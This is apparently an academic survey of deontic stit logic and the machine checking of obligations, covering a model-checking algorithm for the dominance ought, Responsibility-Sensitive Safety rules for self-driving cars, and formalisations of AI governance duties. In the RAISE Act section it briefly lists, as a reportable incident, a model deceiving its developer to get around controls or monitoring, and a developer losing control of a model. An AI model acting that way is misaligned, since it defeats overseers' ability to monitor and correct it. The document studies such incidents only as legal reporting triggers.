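If you ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and do not go today, it seems that you ought to go tomorrow. Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, call this preservation of unfulfilled duties about the future the propagation property. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examine whether the dominance ought has it. A natural candidate is

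⊙[i]XA → X⊙[i]A,

which means that if an agent ought to ensure that A is true next, then at the next moment the agent ought to ensure A.

The implication is invalid. In their counter-model, the only optimal action guarantees A at the next moment, but the agent takes a different action and reaches a moment where the optimal actions do not guarantee A. The update system is an example if we lower the value of h1 from 10 to 6, so that deploying a sound update has no advantage. Testing is then the only undominated action at m0, and the system ought to ensure that there is no outage at the next moment. If it deploys a faulty update instead, it reaches m1, where the outage is settled and the system cannot have a duty to ensure that there is none.

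A duty can also lapse while the agent can still fulfil it. Suppose visiting the relative today is worth 10. If you wait, visiting tomorrow is worth 3 and staying at home is worth 4, because the relative will have other company. Today you ought to ensure that you visit at some time, since the only optimal action is to go now. If you wait, you can still visit tomorrow, but you ought to stay at home. Under the dominance ought, duties at each moment depend on the values at that moment, regardless of what was owed before.

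Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find that the original implication becomes valid if the agent acts optimally:

(⊙[i]XA and i acts optimally) → X⊙[i]A.

The claim that A is settled is correct, although its proof shows only that A is true on the history the agent follows. The proof of a later lemma supplies the missing step by showing that every history open at the next moment belongs to the action the agent has just taken. That action was optimal, so it guaranteed A. A is therefore true on all the remaining histories, which means that it is settled.

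We thus learn very little from the valid pattern. Under the dominance ought, everything settled is obligatory, so the later "duty" exists only because the agent has already ensured A and can no longer fail. Every other agent has the same "duty" for the same reason. If we count only violable duties, as van Berkel does, the conclusion is false whenever the premises are true.

The same reasoning undermines their other two patterns that are valid for optimal agents. In one, an agent ought to ensure that A eventually happens, but A is impossible now. In the other, the agent ought to ensure A now or B next, but rules out A now. In both cases, an optimal action has already guaranteed what remains to be done.

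Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove a pattern that does not require the agent to act optimally. If an agent ought to ensure A now or B next, ensures that A is false now, and can still ensure B next, then at the next moment the agent ought to ensure B. But the pattern holds only in models where, whenever an agent has ruled out A and can still ensure B at the next moment, every optimal action at that moment ensures B. This condition is useful as a requirement on the values a designer chooses, but it yields the later duty whether or not there was an earlier one, so it does not explain why a duty persists.

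Duties can carry forward more substantially if obligation depends on acceptable histories instead of on what a single choice guarantees. One possible rule is that a history acceptable now remains acceptable at every later moment it runs through, and no new histories become acceptable while any of these is open. Under this rule, if all acceptable histories include a visit today or tomorrow, and some postpone it until tomorrow, then someone who waits until tomorrow still ought to visit. They can violate this duty, because other open histories include no visit.

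Broersen and Brunel reach a similar result by considering only ideal histories that share the actual past. Obligations carry forward from states where no duty about the present is violated. After such a violation, the standard becomes a lower level of ideality. In the outage case, h2 meets this lower standard and h3 does not.

### The outage under the five views

To compare what the views require after silence, we need to give the system another choice. Suppose that if it fails to notify its operator at the step after the outage, it can still send a late notice. A late notice is worth 0.5 and continued silence is worth 0. Notifying on time is still worth 1, so the earlier verdicts do not change. As before, p is the probability that the update is sound.

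| View | Before the outage | After the outage | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best futures, ranked by value | must deploy; must notify if there is an outage | must notify | must send the late notice |
| Marked violations, one marker per rule | must avoid an outage; must notify if there is one | must notify | may send it or stay silent; both violations remain marked |
| Dominance ought | may deploy or test; no advance duty to notify | must notify | must send the late notice |
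| Expected ought, applied to whole policies | must test if p is below 0.5 and deploy if above; must notify if there is an outage | must notify | must send the late notice |
| Explicit rules | must avoid an outage; the rule about notices does not yet apply | must notify | no duty to send it unless a rule covers late notices |

The three views that use values require the late notice only because it is worth more than silence. If it were worth 0, they would require nothing, even though the operator never received the notice it was owed. The other two views require the late notice only if we add a further rule, such as one that keeps the duty in force until the system sends a notice. Under that rule, the system must send the late notice whatever its value, and each further step of silence can count as a new violation.

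## Checking by machine whether a model carries an obligation

We could work out these verdicts by hand because the update system has so few histories. The controller of a car can have infinitely many, so its designers need a computer to derive the verdicts. They may ask it three different questions:

| Question | What the computer receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is a formula valid, meaning true in every model? | the formula | "If the system ought to ensure that it notifies its operator, it can ensure this." Yes, for the dominance ought. |
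| Does a model have an obligation? | a model with values, and the content of the obligation | Ought the update system to ensure at m0 that there is no outage? No, for the dominance ought. |
| Does a system meet an obligation? | the system's behaviour, and the content of the obligation | Does a system that always tests prevent outages? Yes. |

The last two answers can differ. For example, a system that always tests prevents outages, although it has no dominance duty to prevent them. Conversely, a system that stays silent after an outage has a duty to notify its operator but does not meet it.

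Ordinary temporal model checking can determine whether a system meets an obligation, as can a monitor that runs alongside it. The views of obligation differ more in how a computer determines which obligations a model has. If the designer has marked the violations, an obligation is a temporal formula about unmarked paths, and existing model checkers can handle it, including MCMAS for models with green and red states. When obligations are defined by expected value, a program can compute an optimal policy and check a PCTL formula against it. A rule engine derives obligations from rules and facts without using a tree. The dominance ought is harder to compute because it requires comparing all the histories in one action with all those in another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed the first model-checking algorithm for it.

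### The algorithm

The algorithm works on a stit automaton, a transition system in which each transition belongs to an action and has a numerical weight. The automaton also has an accumulation function, which turns the weights along an infinite run into the run's value. Different actions must not lead from the same state to the same next state. Otherwise, unfolding the automaton would produce undivided histories that belong to different actions, which stit theory forbids.

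The update system's seven states already meet this condition. We can give each history its value by putting that value (10, 1, 0, 6 or 5) on the loop at the history's endpoint and taking the long-run average of the weights. Every run reaches an endpoint within two steps and stays there, so its average is the weight of that loop.

To find out whether an agent ought to ensure A, the algorithm takes five steps:

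1. List the actions available in the initial state.
2. For each action, build an automaton whose runs are exactly the original runs that begin with that action. To do this, copy the original, delete all other actions from the copy's initial state, and redirect any transition that returns to that state into the original automaton, where every action is available again.
3. Compute the lowest and highest values, ℓ and u, of the runs that begin with each action.
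4. Discard an action if the lowest value of some other action is above its highest value.
5. For each remaining action, use a CTL* model checker to test whether A is true on every run that begins with it. The obligation exists if and only if every remaining action passes.

At m0, deploying has the interval from 0 to 10 and testing from 5 to 6. Neither interval lies wholly above the other, so both actions remain. Testing passes the check for "there is never an outage" but deploying fails it, so the system has no duty to ensure that there is never an outage. At m1, notifying has the interval from 1 to 1 and silence from 0 to 0. Only notifying remains, so the system has a duty to notify.

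Other views use only one end of each interval. On the best-futures view, the system must deploy because deploying has the higher upper end, 10 compared with 6. On the cautious view, it must test because testing has the higher lower end, 5 compared with 0.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the complexity as

O(2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|)),

where σ is the largest number of transitions that leave any state, |T| is the number of states and transitions, |φ| is the length of the formula and c is the cost of computing an action's lowest and highest values. Apart from c and the factor σ, the time grows in proportion to the size of the automaton and exponentially with the length of the formula. That is a favourable combination, since requirements are usually short and models are large.

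The computation time c depends on the accumulation function. For a discounted sum, the program treats every transition as the choice of a single decision-maker and solves the resulting MDP to find the best run. It then reverses the sign of every weight and repeats the calculation to find the worst. Another natural choice for a car is the minimum, where each weight is the time to a collision and the value of a run is the shortest such time along it. For this case, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider every run that follows a path into a simple loop and stays there. The number of simple loops can grow exponentially with the number of states, so listing them may take much longer than the rest of the computation. It would be faster to delete all transitions with weights below some threshold, test whether an infinite run remains, and vary the threshold.

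The accumulation function also affects whether the past matters. With discounted sums or long-run averages, a state carries the same obligations however the system reached it, because the past changes the values of all open histories in the same way. With the minimum, the past can remove an obligation. If a car has come within one second of a collision, no continuation can have a value above 1. Keeping two seconds away from now on is then no better than keeping one second away, so the near miss has removed any duty to leave a larger margin. A designer who uses the minimum should therefore calculate it only from the current state onward.

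### Duties that the intervals miss

Step 4 compares whole intervals, but Horty's definition compares actions separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, the 2020 conference version of this work, treats the two comparisons as the same in its correctness proof. They are the same, apart from ties, if there is only one agent, but they can differ if there are several.

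Suppose again that a successful deployment is worth only 6 and that the environment is a second agent. Testing then dominates deploying, so the system ought to ensure that there is no outage. But the possible values now range from 0 to 6 for deploying and from 5 to 6 for testing. These intervals overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and does not report the obligation.

This error can make the algorithm miss a duty, but not report one that doesn't exist. If one action's interval lies wholly above another's, the first action is better whatever the other agents do, so the algorithm never discards an optimal action. Permission here is the absence of a contrary duty, so when the algorithm misses a duty, it reports a permission that the agent doesn't have, in this case to leave an outage possible.

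Computing a separate interval for each combination of the other agents' actions would fix the problem, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The model would also have to record who makes each choice. Concurrent game structures record this, since all agents choose at once in every state and their joint choice determines the next state. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* uses these structures to interpret a language that adds individual agency to CTL*.

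### Conditional duties

For a duty that applies only if B is true, the algorithm compares only the histories on which B is true. It requires B to have a finite horizon τ, meaning that τ steps are always enough to establish whether B is true. The program follows the automaton to that depth, keeps the beginnings of runs that satisfy B, and computes values for what can follow each of them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the complexity as

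O(σ(|T| + σ^τ · |T|² · 2^|B| + σ^τ · c) + σ|T| · 2^|φ|).

The new factor σ^τ makes the time exponential in the horizon. With four transitions from each state and a horizon of ten steps, there are about a million beginnings to examine.

The published pseudocode combines these results incorrectly. An action's lowest value should be the smallest of the lowest values that the program found for its beginnings, but the pseudocode takes the largest. Consider a condition that excludes nothing, such as "the update will prove sound or faulty". Deploying has one beginning worth 10 and another worth between 0 and 1, and testing has one worth 6 and another worth 5. The pseudocode would assign the interval 10 to 10 to deploying and 6 to 6 to testing, so the system would have a duty to deploy. Taking the smallest restores the correct intervals and removes this duty.

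### Formalising Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Before a program can check a duty, someone has to write it as a formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division for how self-driving cars should behave. Its designers meant it to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. It has six rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
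2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. When changing lanes, there is no need to wait forever for a perfect gap.

The proposal gives equations for the underlying physics but does not state the rules in any logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four of the rules and left out rules 4 and 5, which they considered too vague.

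Even rule 1 has two readings. On the guarantee reading, the car ought to ensure that it does not hit the car ahead. On the refraining reading, it ought to ensure that it does not deliberately bring about such a collision. "Deliberately" here has the sense of the deliberative stit, meaning that the car's action guarantees the collision and the collision was not already settled.

| Situation | Guarantee reading | Refraining reading |
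|---|---|---|
| A collision is unavoidable | no duty | trivially met |
| Some actions leave a collision open, and none rules it out | no duty | met by any action that does not guarantee a collision |

The second row applies to most traffic, since over a long enough period no present action can rule out a collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that a car would then repeatedly violate the guarantee reading. But by their own definition the car has no such duty, because nobody has a dominance duty to ensure something they cannot ensure. The conference version contains a similar mistake. It describes the guarantee reading as a duty that remains in force when a collision is unavoidable, although nobody could meet it.

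The refraining reading is very easy to satisfy. A car that tailgates at high speed satisfies it as long as the driver ahead might not brake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest leaving the rest to a lower-level controller that reacts faster, so the formula itself provides little of the safety. The update system likewise cannot violate such a duty at m0. A designer who gets a positive result from the algorithm should therefore check whether the system could have violated the duty.

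Rule 3 shows how a formula can have unintended consequences. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first write it as a duty to ensure that either the car does not proceed or everyone has given way to it. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, this formula implies a duty to make everyone else give way. They replace it with "always, if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". But "if not granted, then does not proceed" is equivalent to "granted or does not proceed", so in the same situation the new formula implies a duty to be granted right of way. In a model where the sliding car cannot influence the others, neither version can be true at that moment, and the car has no such duty.

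They also note that traffic would stop if every car waited for the others to give way, so they add a duty for all the cars as a group to give way to one of them.

The meaning of Rule 6 changed between the two versions of the work. In the 2020 version, a car that wants to change lanes must not insist on waiting for the other car to give way, and the paper says that assertive driving sometimes requires a car to force its way. In the 2021 version, this is only a permission, so the car may drive as cautiously as it likes. The original proposal warns that over-cautious cars would block traffic, which could support either version. The difference matters a great deal to a manufacturer because only the obligation makes excessive caution a fault.

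The conference version also describes models that are supposed to have both the right-of-way duty and the duty to be assertive. But every optimal action in such a model contains a history on which the car proceeds without right of way. No optimal action rules this out, so the model lacks the right-of-way duty by definition. The conference version omits the proof, and the 2021 version drops the claim. Running the algorithm on one of these models would have exposed the error.

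### Do the rules let a car cause other cars' accidents?

The most striking finding is that RSS makes a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and each of the other cars, not for accidents it may cause between two others. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car may then run into that car.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise refraining with the deliberative stit ("sees to it that") operator. A car refrains from bringing about an accident when it is able to bring it about but does not. Refraining from refraining therefore means bringing the accident about. They interpret Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as allowing a car to refrain from refraining, and conclude that it allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

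The logical equivalence is sound for this operator, but the conclusion depends on how the paper connects the logic to the rules. The paper assumes that a car is permitted to do whatever it has no responsibility for, but a set of rules about responsibility might leave that matter to other laws. The formula also represents facilitating an accident as guaranteeing it. In the braking example, the driver behind might react well, so repeated braking does not guarantee a crash, and the driver who brakes has not "seen to it" that there is one. A definition of facilitation would have to refer to probabilities or causes instead. Rule 5, one of the two rules that the paper does not formalise, requires a car to avoid accidents where it can but does not specify whose accidents.

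Even so, the recommendation that RSS consider longer chains of interaction is reasonable. The examples of braking and sudden lane changes support it without any formal logic. The formalisation adds a precise place to look for a gap, the step from "not responsible" to "permitted".

### A controller for highway driving

To test the algorithm, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a Python program that calls an existing model checker, nuXmv, for the temporal part. They applied it to a published controller that lets a car merge onto a highway, cruise and exit. The controller's designer had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it. In the stit automaton, however, almost every state has a transition to a collision, because another car without the controller may drive recklessly. The only important exception is the state in which the car has safely given up trying to enter.

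The program first confirmed three properties in CTL*: on some path the car enters the highway, on some path it reaches the exit within four steps, and on some path it never collides. It then checked for obligations and permissions.

Outside the safe state, the car has no duty to ensure that it never collides, or even that it does not collide at the next step, because it cannot guarantee either. It also has no duty to avoid collisions on the condition that there are none. This is because the condition in a conditional duty affects which actions count as best, but those actions must then guarantee the result on all their histories, including those where the condition is false. If the definition required the result only where the condition is true, this duty would hold automatically. "There is never a collision" has no finite horizon, so it falls outside the stated scope of the conditional algorithm,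 but the verdict is still correct because every available action leaves a collision possible.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group. Alternatively, a single car could have a duty to keep the probability of a collision low, which the strategic ought allows. It may be able to meet that duty even when other cars are reckless.

They then changed the automaton in two ways. The car can now merge civilly, after which it always yields, or uncivilly, after which it might not. They also added a second car, and a collision happens only if the first car refuses to yield while the second is determined to be aggressive. Finally, they changed the weights of this second automaton so that refusing to yield became one of the best actions.

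| Property | Original | Modified, yielding weighted heavily | Modified, refusing to yield also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty never to collide, from the start | no | no | not reported |
| Duty not to collide at the next step, when entering | no | yes | no |
| Permission to exit early | yes, within four steps | not always: no permission to exit at once after a civil merge if civil cruising is the best action | not reported |
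| Permission not to insist on waiting for right of way | yes | no | yes |
| Permission to ensure that it does not wait for right of way | no | no | yes |

As before, permission requires only that some optimal action leave the result possible. In the original automaton, the car's permission not to "deliberately" wait is trivial, because every run from that state involves waiting. Waiting is therefore settled, and the car can never do it "deliberately".

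Rewarding civil driving in the modified automaton can give the car a duty to avoid a collision at the next step but also take away its permission to exit at once. That would be a problem for an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early, and the designer may not have thought about exits. Rewarding assertive driving restores the permission to push ahead and removes the duty to avoid the collision. The algorithm reveals these side effects before anyone builds the car. It doesn't show which weights are right, and a designer who wants a particular duty still has to adjust the weights by hand and run the check again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest automating this adjustment as a next step.

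The study is good evidence that the method can find unexpected duties and permissions, but weak evidence of how it would perform on an industrial model. The automaton is small enough to draw in a single figure, and the paper reports verdicts but no running times.

### Proving that a formula holds in every model

A standards body may have only a list of duties and facts, with no model to check. If it wants to know what follows from them in any system that fits the description, it is asking a question of validity.

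*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm that decides whether a formula is valid in the logic of the dominance ought. The algorithm assumes that the formula is false at some world, then adds the facts and worlds that this assumption requires. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, the record of the search is a proof of the formula. If some continuation has nothing left to add and contains no contradiction, it describes a finite counter-model.

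A naive search can run forever. To make the formula "agent 1 can ensure p, or agent 2 can ensure q" false, for example, the search must give every world a companion in which agent 1 makes the same choice and p is false, and another in which agent 2 makes the same choice and q is false. Each companion it adds meets one of these requirements but must get a new companion to meet the other, so the search keeps adding worlds. Lyon and van Berkel detect when a new world repeats an earlier one in the relevant respects and reuse the earlier world. They prove that the search then always ends with the right answer.

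They apply the algorithm to three tasks, using a character called Yara who has promised to return a hammer before noon:

- Duty checking: does Yara have a duty to walk, given that walking would get her there in time? No, because there is a counter-model in which she arrives in time by other means. If walking is the only way to arrive in time, the algorithm finds a proof that she ought to walk.
- Compliance checking: may Yara take the car? The algorithm looks for a duty not to take it and finds none.
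- Joint fulfilment: can Yara keep both this promise and a promise to collect a package, if doing one rules out the other? No, because the duties and facts together entail a contradiction.

The compliance check is only as reliable as the list of facts. The example does not establish that the car would get Yara there before noon. If the car would be too late, taking it would break the promise, but the algorithm could not detect this until someone added that fact to the list.

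In the update example, suppose the operator imposes a duty to ensure that there is no outage. The system's duty to test follows if we add the premise "whenever the system ensures that there is no outage, it tests", which is true at m0. The premise "testing prevents outages" is not enough, since another action might prevent them too. The simpler premise "whenever there is no outage, the system has tested" is false, because on h1 there is no outage even though the system does not test.

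Such general answers require a lot of computation. Complexity theorists usually study satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so an algorithm for satisfiability can also test validity.

| Language | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Stit with one agent, without time or duties | NP-complete |
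| Stit with two or more agents, without time or duties | NEXPTIME-complete |
| CTL | complete for exponential time |
| CTL* | complete for doubly exponential time |
| A temporal stit logic without the operator for joint action | complete for doubly exponential time |

The first two results come from *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007). NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a correct guess in exponential time. Adding duties cannot make the problem easier, because the richer language contains every formula of the simpler one. Lyon and van Berkel prove that their search ends but leave implementing theorem provers to future work.

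Adding time to the logic appears to increase the computation required more than adding agents does. According to *Satisfiability Games for Branching-Time Logics* (2013), CTL* requires doubly exponential time even without agents, which means the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. The temporal stit logic in the last row, whose complexity Rong and Ding cite, is in the same class, so adding individual agency to branching time does not raise the complexity class.

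In 2024, Lyon and van Berkel described decidability as an open question for various temporal extensions of deontic stit. Rong and Ding have since settled it for their own logic. Checking whether a given automaton has a particular duty takes much less computation than deciding the logic, because the model-checking algorithm examines only that automaton. For a CTL* formula of length 10, the exponential factor in the algorithm's running time is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, whereas a doubly exponential factor would be 2 to the power 2¹⁰, which has more than 300 digits.

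## Writing governance duties for AI systems as formulas

Anyone who writes a legal duty as a formula has to settle questions that laws and standards leave to courts, regulators and common sense.

### A duty to report within 72 hours

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers, who train general-purpose AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

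- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where a catastrophic risk is roughly one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
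- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the Act, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The "or" allows two readings. To write them as formulas, consider a single incident and let each step last one hour. Let s be true at each hour when one of the two starting events occurs, and let r be true from the hour of the developer's report onwards. F≤72 r means that r is true now or within the next 72 steps.

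- The earlier clock decides: G(s → F≤72 r). The developer must have reported within 72 hours of every start.
- The later clock decides: Fs → F(s ∧ F≤72 r). If a clock starts, the developer must have reported within 72 hours of at least one start.

Suppose the developer learns the facts at hour 0.

| Determination | Report | Earlier clock decides | Later clock decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour 48 | hour 60 | kept | kept |
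| hour 48 | hour 100 | broken at hour 72 | kept |
| hour 48 | hour 130 | broken at hour 72 | broken at hour 120 |
| never | never | broken at hour 72 | broken, but at no particular hour |

In the last row, the developer could still make a determination at any time and start a new clock. If the later clock sets the deadline, the duty therefore works like one without a deadline, and a developer could put off a provable breach indefinitely by never making a determination. This is a good reason to use the earlier clock, but a developer normally learns the facts before making a determination, so the determination clock would then hardly ever matter. If the earlier clock sets the deadline, the duty fits the deadline operator O(A ≤ δ), where A is r and δ becomes true 72 hours after the first clock starts.

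Both clocks start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. Suppose a frontier developer operates the update system from the running example, and the outage involves a loss of control that injures someone. On h2 the system notifies the developer, which starts the clock. On h3 the system sends no notice, so the clock starts only if the developer finds out some other way. A developer that never finds out never has a duty to report. A formula that started the clock at the outage would count h3 as a breach even though the developer did not know about the outage.

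The definition of an incident also depends on time. If someone steals a model's weights, the theft counts under the first heading only once it has led to an injury. Whether there will be an incident is not settled at the time of the theft, so the formula has to refer back from the injury to the theft. An earlier list of incidents described by the National Law Review included theft of the weights and unauthorised use of a model without mentioning injury, so anyone who had formalised that list would have to redo the work.

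The duty belongs to the developer, not the AI system, and it binds frontier developers of every size. However, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* also describes enforcement against large developers. If the violation marker meant "liable to a penalty", as Anderson first proposed, smaller developers would have no duty. The marker should therefore record the breach, and a separate rule should attach the penalty.

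It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is a frontier developer, because the Act counts the computing power used in the original training run toward the total. The modeller must also decide what the developer has to guarantee. If the duty is to see to it that the office receives a report, and the office's website is down, no action by the developer guarantees this. The developer would then have no duty under the dominance ought, but would be in breach under a deadline with a marker. Requiring only that the developer send the report avoids both results.

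Apart from a possible penalty, the Act does not state what a developer owes after hour 72. The duty could lapse, continue until the developer reports, or produce a new violation with each further day without a report. Because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, a court could treat a late report as less serious than none, but the Act does not rank them. The Act permits a developer to amend a report it has filed. The department might settle the matter by regulation, since *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes its rulemaking powers as broad.

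Two further provisions affect the formula. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty needs its own marker. A developer can also declare that it will follow a federal reporting standard designated by the office, and it then complies with the reporting duty to the extent that it meets that standard. As with the fictional Privacy Act, a set of rules is easier to adapt to such a change than a temporal formula.

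### What the EU AI Act requires of a logic

The reporting duty combines a deadline, a belief and an agent, and such combinations are common. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) examines the Act to identify which kinds of statement a logic would have to represent.

| Kind of statement | Example from the Act | Logic suggested |
|---|---|---|
| obligation, prohibition, permission | high-risk systems "shall" comply with the requirements | SDL |
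| contrary-to-duty obligation | a provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply | dyadic deontic logic |
| duty of a particular agent | providers must have a quality management system | stit |
| belief | a provider "has reason to consider" that a system does not comply | epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief |
| time | importers must check a system before placing it on the market | tense logic |
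| exception | the ban on live biometric identification by police does not cover certain purposes | non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion |
| degree | "to the extent to which" | fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees |

A single sentence often needs several of these. Article 20 requires a provider who has reason to consider that a high-risk system does not comply to take corrective action "immediately", so it involves a contrary-to-duty obligation, an agent, a belief and a time limit. In Article 36, one agent's violation creates a duty for another. If an organisation that assesses AI systems fails in its duties, the national authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

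For contrary-to-duty obligations, Lawniczak uses the dyadic deontic logic of Carmo and Jones, which separates ideal from actual duties. Each world has a set of actual alternatives, which are still open, and a set of potential alternatives, which includes the actual ones and can include some that are no longer open. A third component specifies what is obligatory relative to each set of worlds. Ideal duties are relative to the potential alternatives and actual duties to the actual ones. After the outage in the running example, the actual alternatives are h2 and h3, while the potential ones can include all five histories. Ideally there ought to be no outage, but the system's actual duty is to notify its operator.

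Lawniczak avoids SDL because it becomes inconsistent in such cases. For Article 20, however, the inconsistency depends on a sentence that Lawniczak added to match Chisholm's puzzle: if the system complies, the provider must *not* take corrective action. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading. Without the added prohibition, SDL yields a duty to comply and a duty to correct the failure to comply, which is the pragmatic oddity again rather than a contradiction. The better reason for a richer logic is that SDL cannot rank a corrected failure above an uncorrected one.

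The tests used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which one can define other logics. Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, on prohibited practices, and two contrary-to-duty cases, one about providers and one about importers. A proof-search tool derived the expected duties. A tool that searches for small models found models of both contrary-to-duty cases, so their premises are consistent. In the provider's case, it also found a counter-model to a duty to kill everyone. This check is useful because contradictory premises would have let the prover derive that duty.

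The successful encodings leave out parts of the articles. Article 20 applies when a provider believes or has reason to believe that its system does not comply, but the encoded duty depends on whether the system actually complies. The encoding also omits "immediately" and does not specify who has the duty. The published formulas for both cases use a single obligation operator, so they don't test the distinction between ideal and actual duties.

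Adding agents was harder. Lawniczak encoded a temporal deontic stit logic and proved most of its axioms, but the model finder found no model because it looks only for finite ones. The logic has only infinite models, since every world has a later one, "later" is transitive and no world is later than itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this problem by using an automaton, which describes an infinite tree with finitely many states. Lawniczak instead extended dyadic deontic logic with agents in two ways. The version with a fixed obligation operator for each agent handled contrary-to-duty cases, but the model finder found models with at most two worlds. The more flexible version handled those cases less well, and the model finder found only one-world models.

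The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) and other papers from early 2026 give August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment has since postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### When the facts are premises

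Lawniczak used invented cases to test what follows from a law. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) tried to check real decisions, using a logic that combines SDL with linear time. They studied COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and a model that approves or rejects loans. Their data came from public datasets on Kaggle and the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

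The paper's first axioms state that an ethical system is always fair and transparent, that an unfair system is biased, and that a biased system is not ethical. Other axioms are much more doubtful. One states that any system with after-the-fact explanations is ethical, which implies that adding an explanation tool to a loan model makes the model fair forever. Another states that a system that keeps learning eventually loses its bias. The paper then derives as a theorem that such a system's bias will disappear after deployment, but this only repeats the axiom.

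Priya T.V. and Rao wrote five properties for each system and tested them with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

| | COMPAS | Result | Loan model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | may assess people with prior offences | satisfied | must decide on every application | satisfied |
| b | must assess people without using sensitive attributes | failed | approves anyone with a high enough income or credit score | satisfied |
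| c | must not label people reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | failed | must treat similar applicants alike | failed |
| d | must not label people without prior offences reoffenders | failed | must not decide on the basis of sensitive attributes | failed |
| e | people it labels reoffenders may appeal | satisfied | people it rejects may appeal | satisfied |

Several of the formulas do not match their descriptions, so the failures may not reveal discrimination. Property (b) for COMPAS includes the conditional "if the system does not consider sensitive attributes, it assesses the person". In the data, "considers sensitive attributes" means the person's recorded race is African-American, and "assesses the person" means the person reoffended. The conditional is therefore false for anyone of another recorded race who did not reoffend, whatever COMPAS predicted.

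Property (c) for COMPAS is ¬P(η → σ), where η means that the system considers sensitive attributes and σ that it labels the person a reoffender. In SDL, ¬PA is equivalent to O¬A, and η → σ is false only when η is true and σ is false. The formula is therefore equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ), which means that the system ought to consider everyone's sensitive attributes and label nobody a reoffender. Property (d) for the loan model has the same form, so it requires the model to consider sensitive attributes and reject everyone. Property (a) for the loan model requires it to approve or not approve each application, which no system could fail to do.

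To test whether race affects a decision, one would compare the system's decisions for two people who differ only in race. Priya T.V. and Rao define this as counterfactual fairness, but the formulas they test for sensitive attributes do not express it.

Z3 also receives all the facts about each person as premises. The published algorithm for the loan model includes the premise that the system lets a person appeal exactly when it has rejected them. The solver can use this to confirm that rejected applicants may appeal, but nobody has checked whether the lender has an appeals process. Similarly, a prover could confirm that a developer who learned of an incident at hour 0 and reported it at hour 60 met New York's deadline, but not that the developer learned of it at hour 0.

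A "satisfied" result may show only that a property is consistent with the facts, because the published algorithms don't check whether it follows from them. They also include no axioms for "permitted" and "obligatory", so a property can pass merely because nothing rules it out. The algorithm for COMPAS never removes a property after testing it, and adding formulas to a contradictory set cannot make it consistent, so property (e) could not have passed after property (b) failed. Since (e) is reported as passing, the program that produced the results must have differed from the published one.

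Priya T.V. and Rao acknowledge that they checked recorded decisions, not the inner workings of either model, and that they are not making claims about deployed systems. Their study shows how to connect a data set to a solver but does not establish that either system discriminates.

### Policies on paths

Recorded decisions are available only afterwards, which is too late to prevent a violation. Kaptein and colleagues propose to evaluate each step of a language-model agent before it happens, taking into account everything the agent has done so far. The subtitle of their paper is *Policies on Paths*. A path is a finite sequence of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A policy is a function

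π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent, Pᵢ is its path up to step i, s* is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The value is the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same value, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

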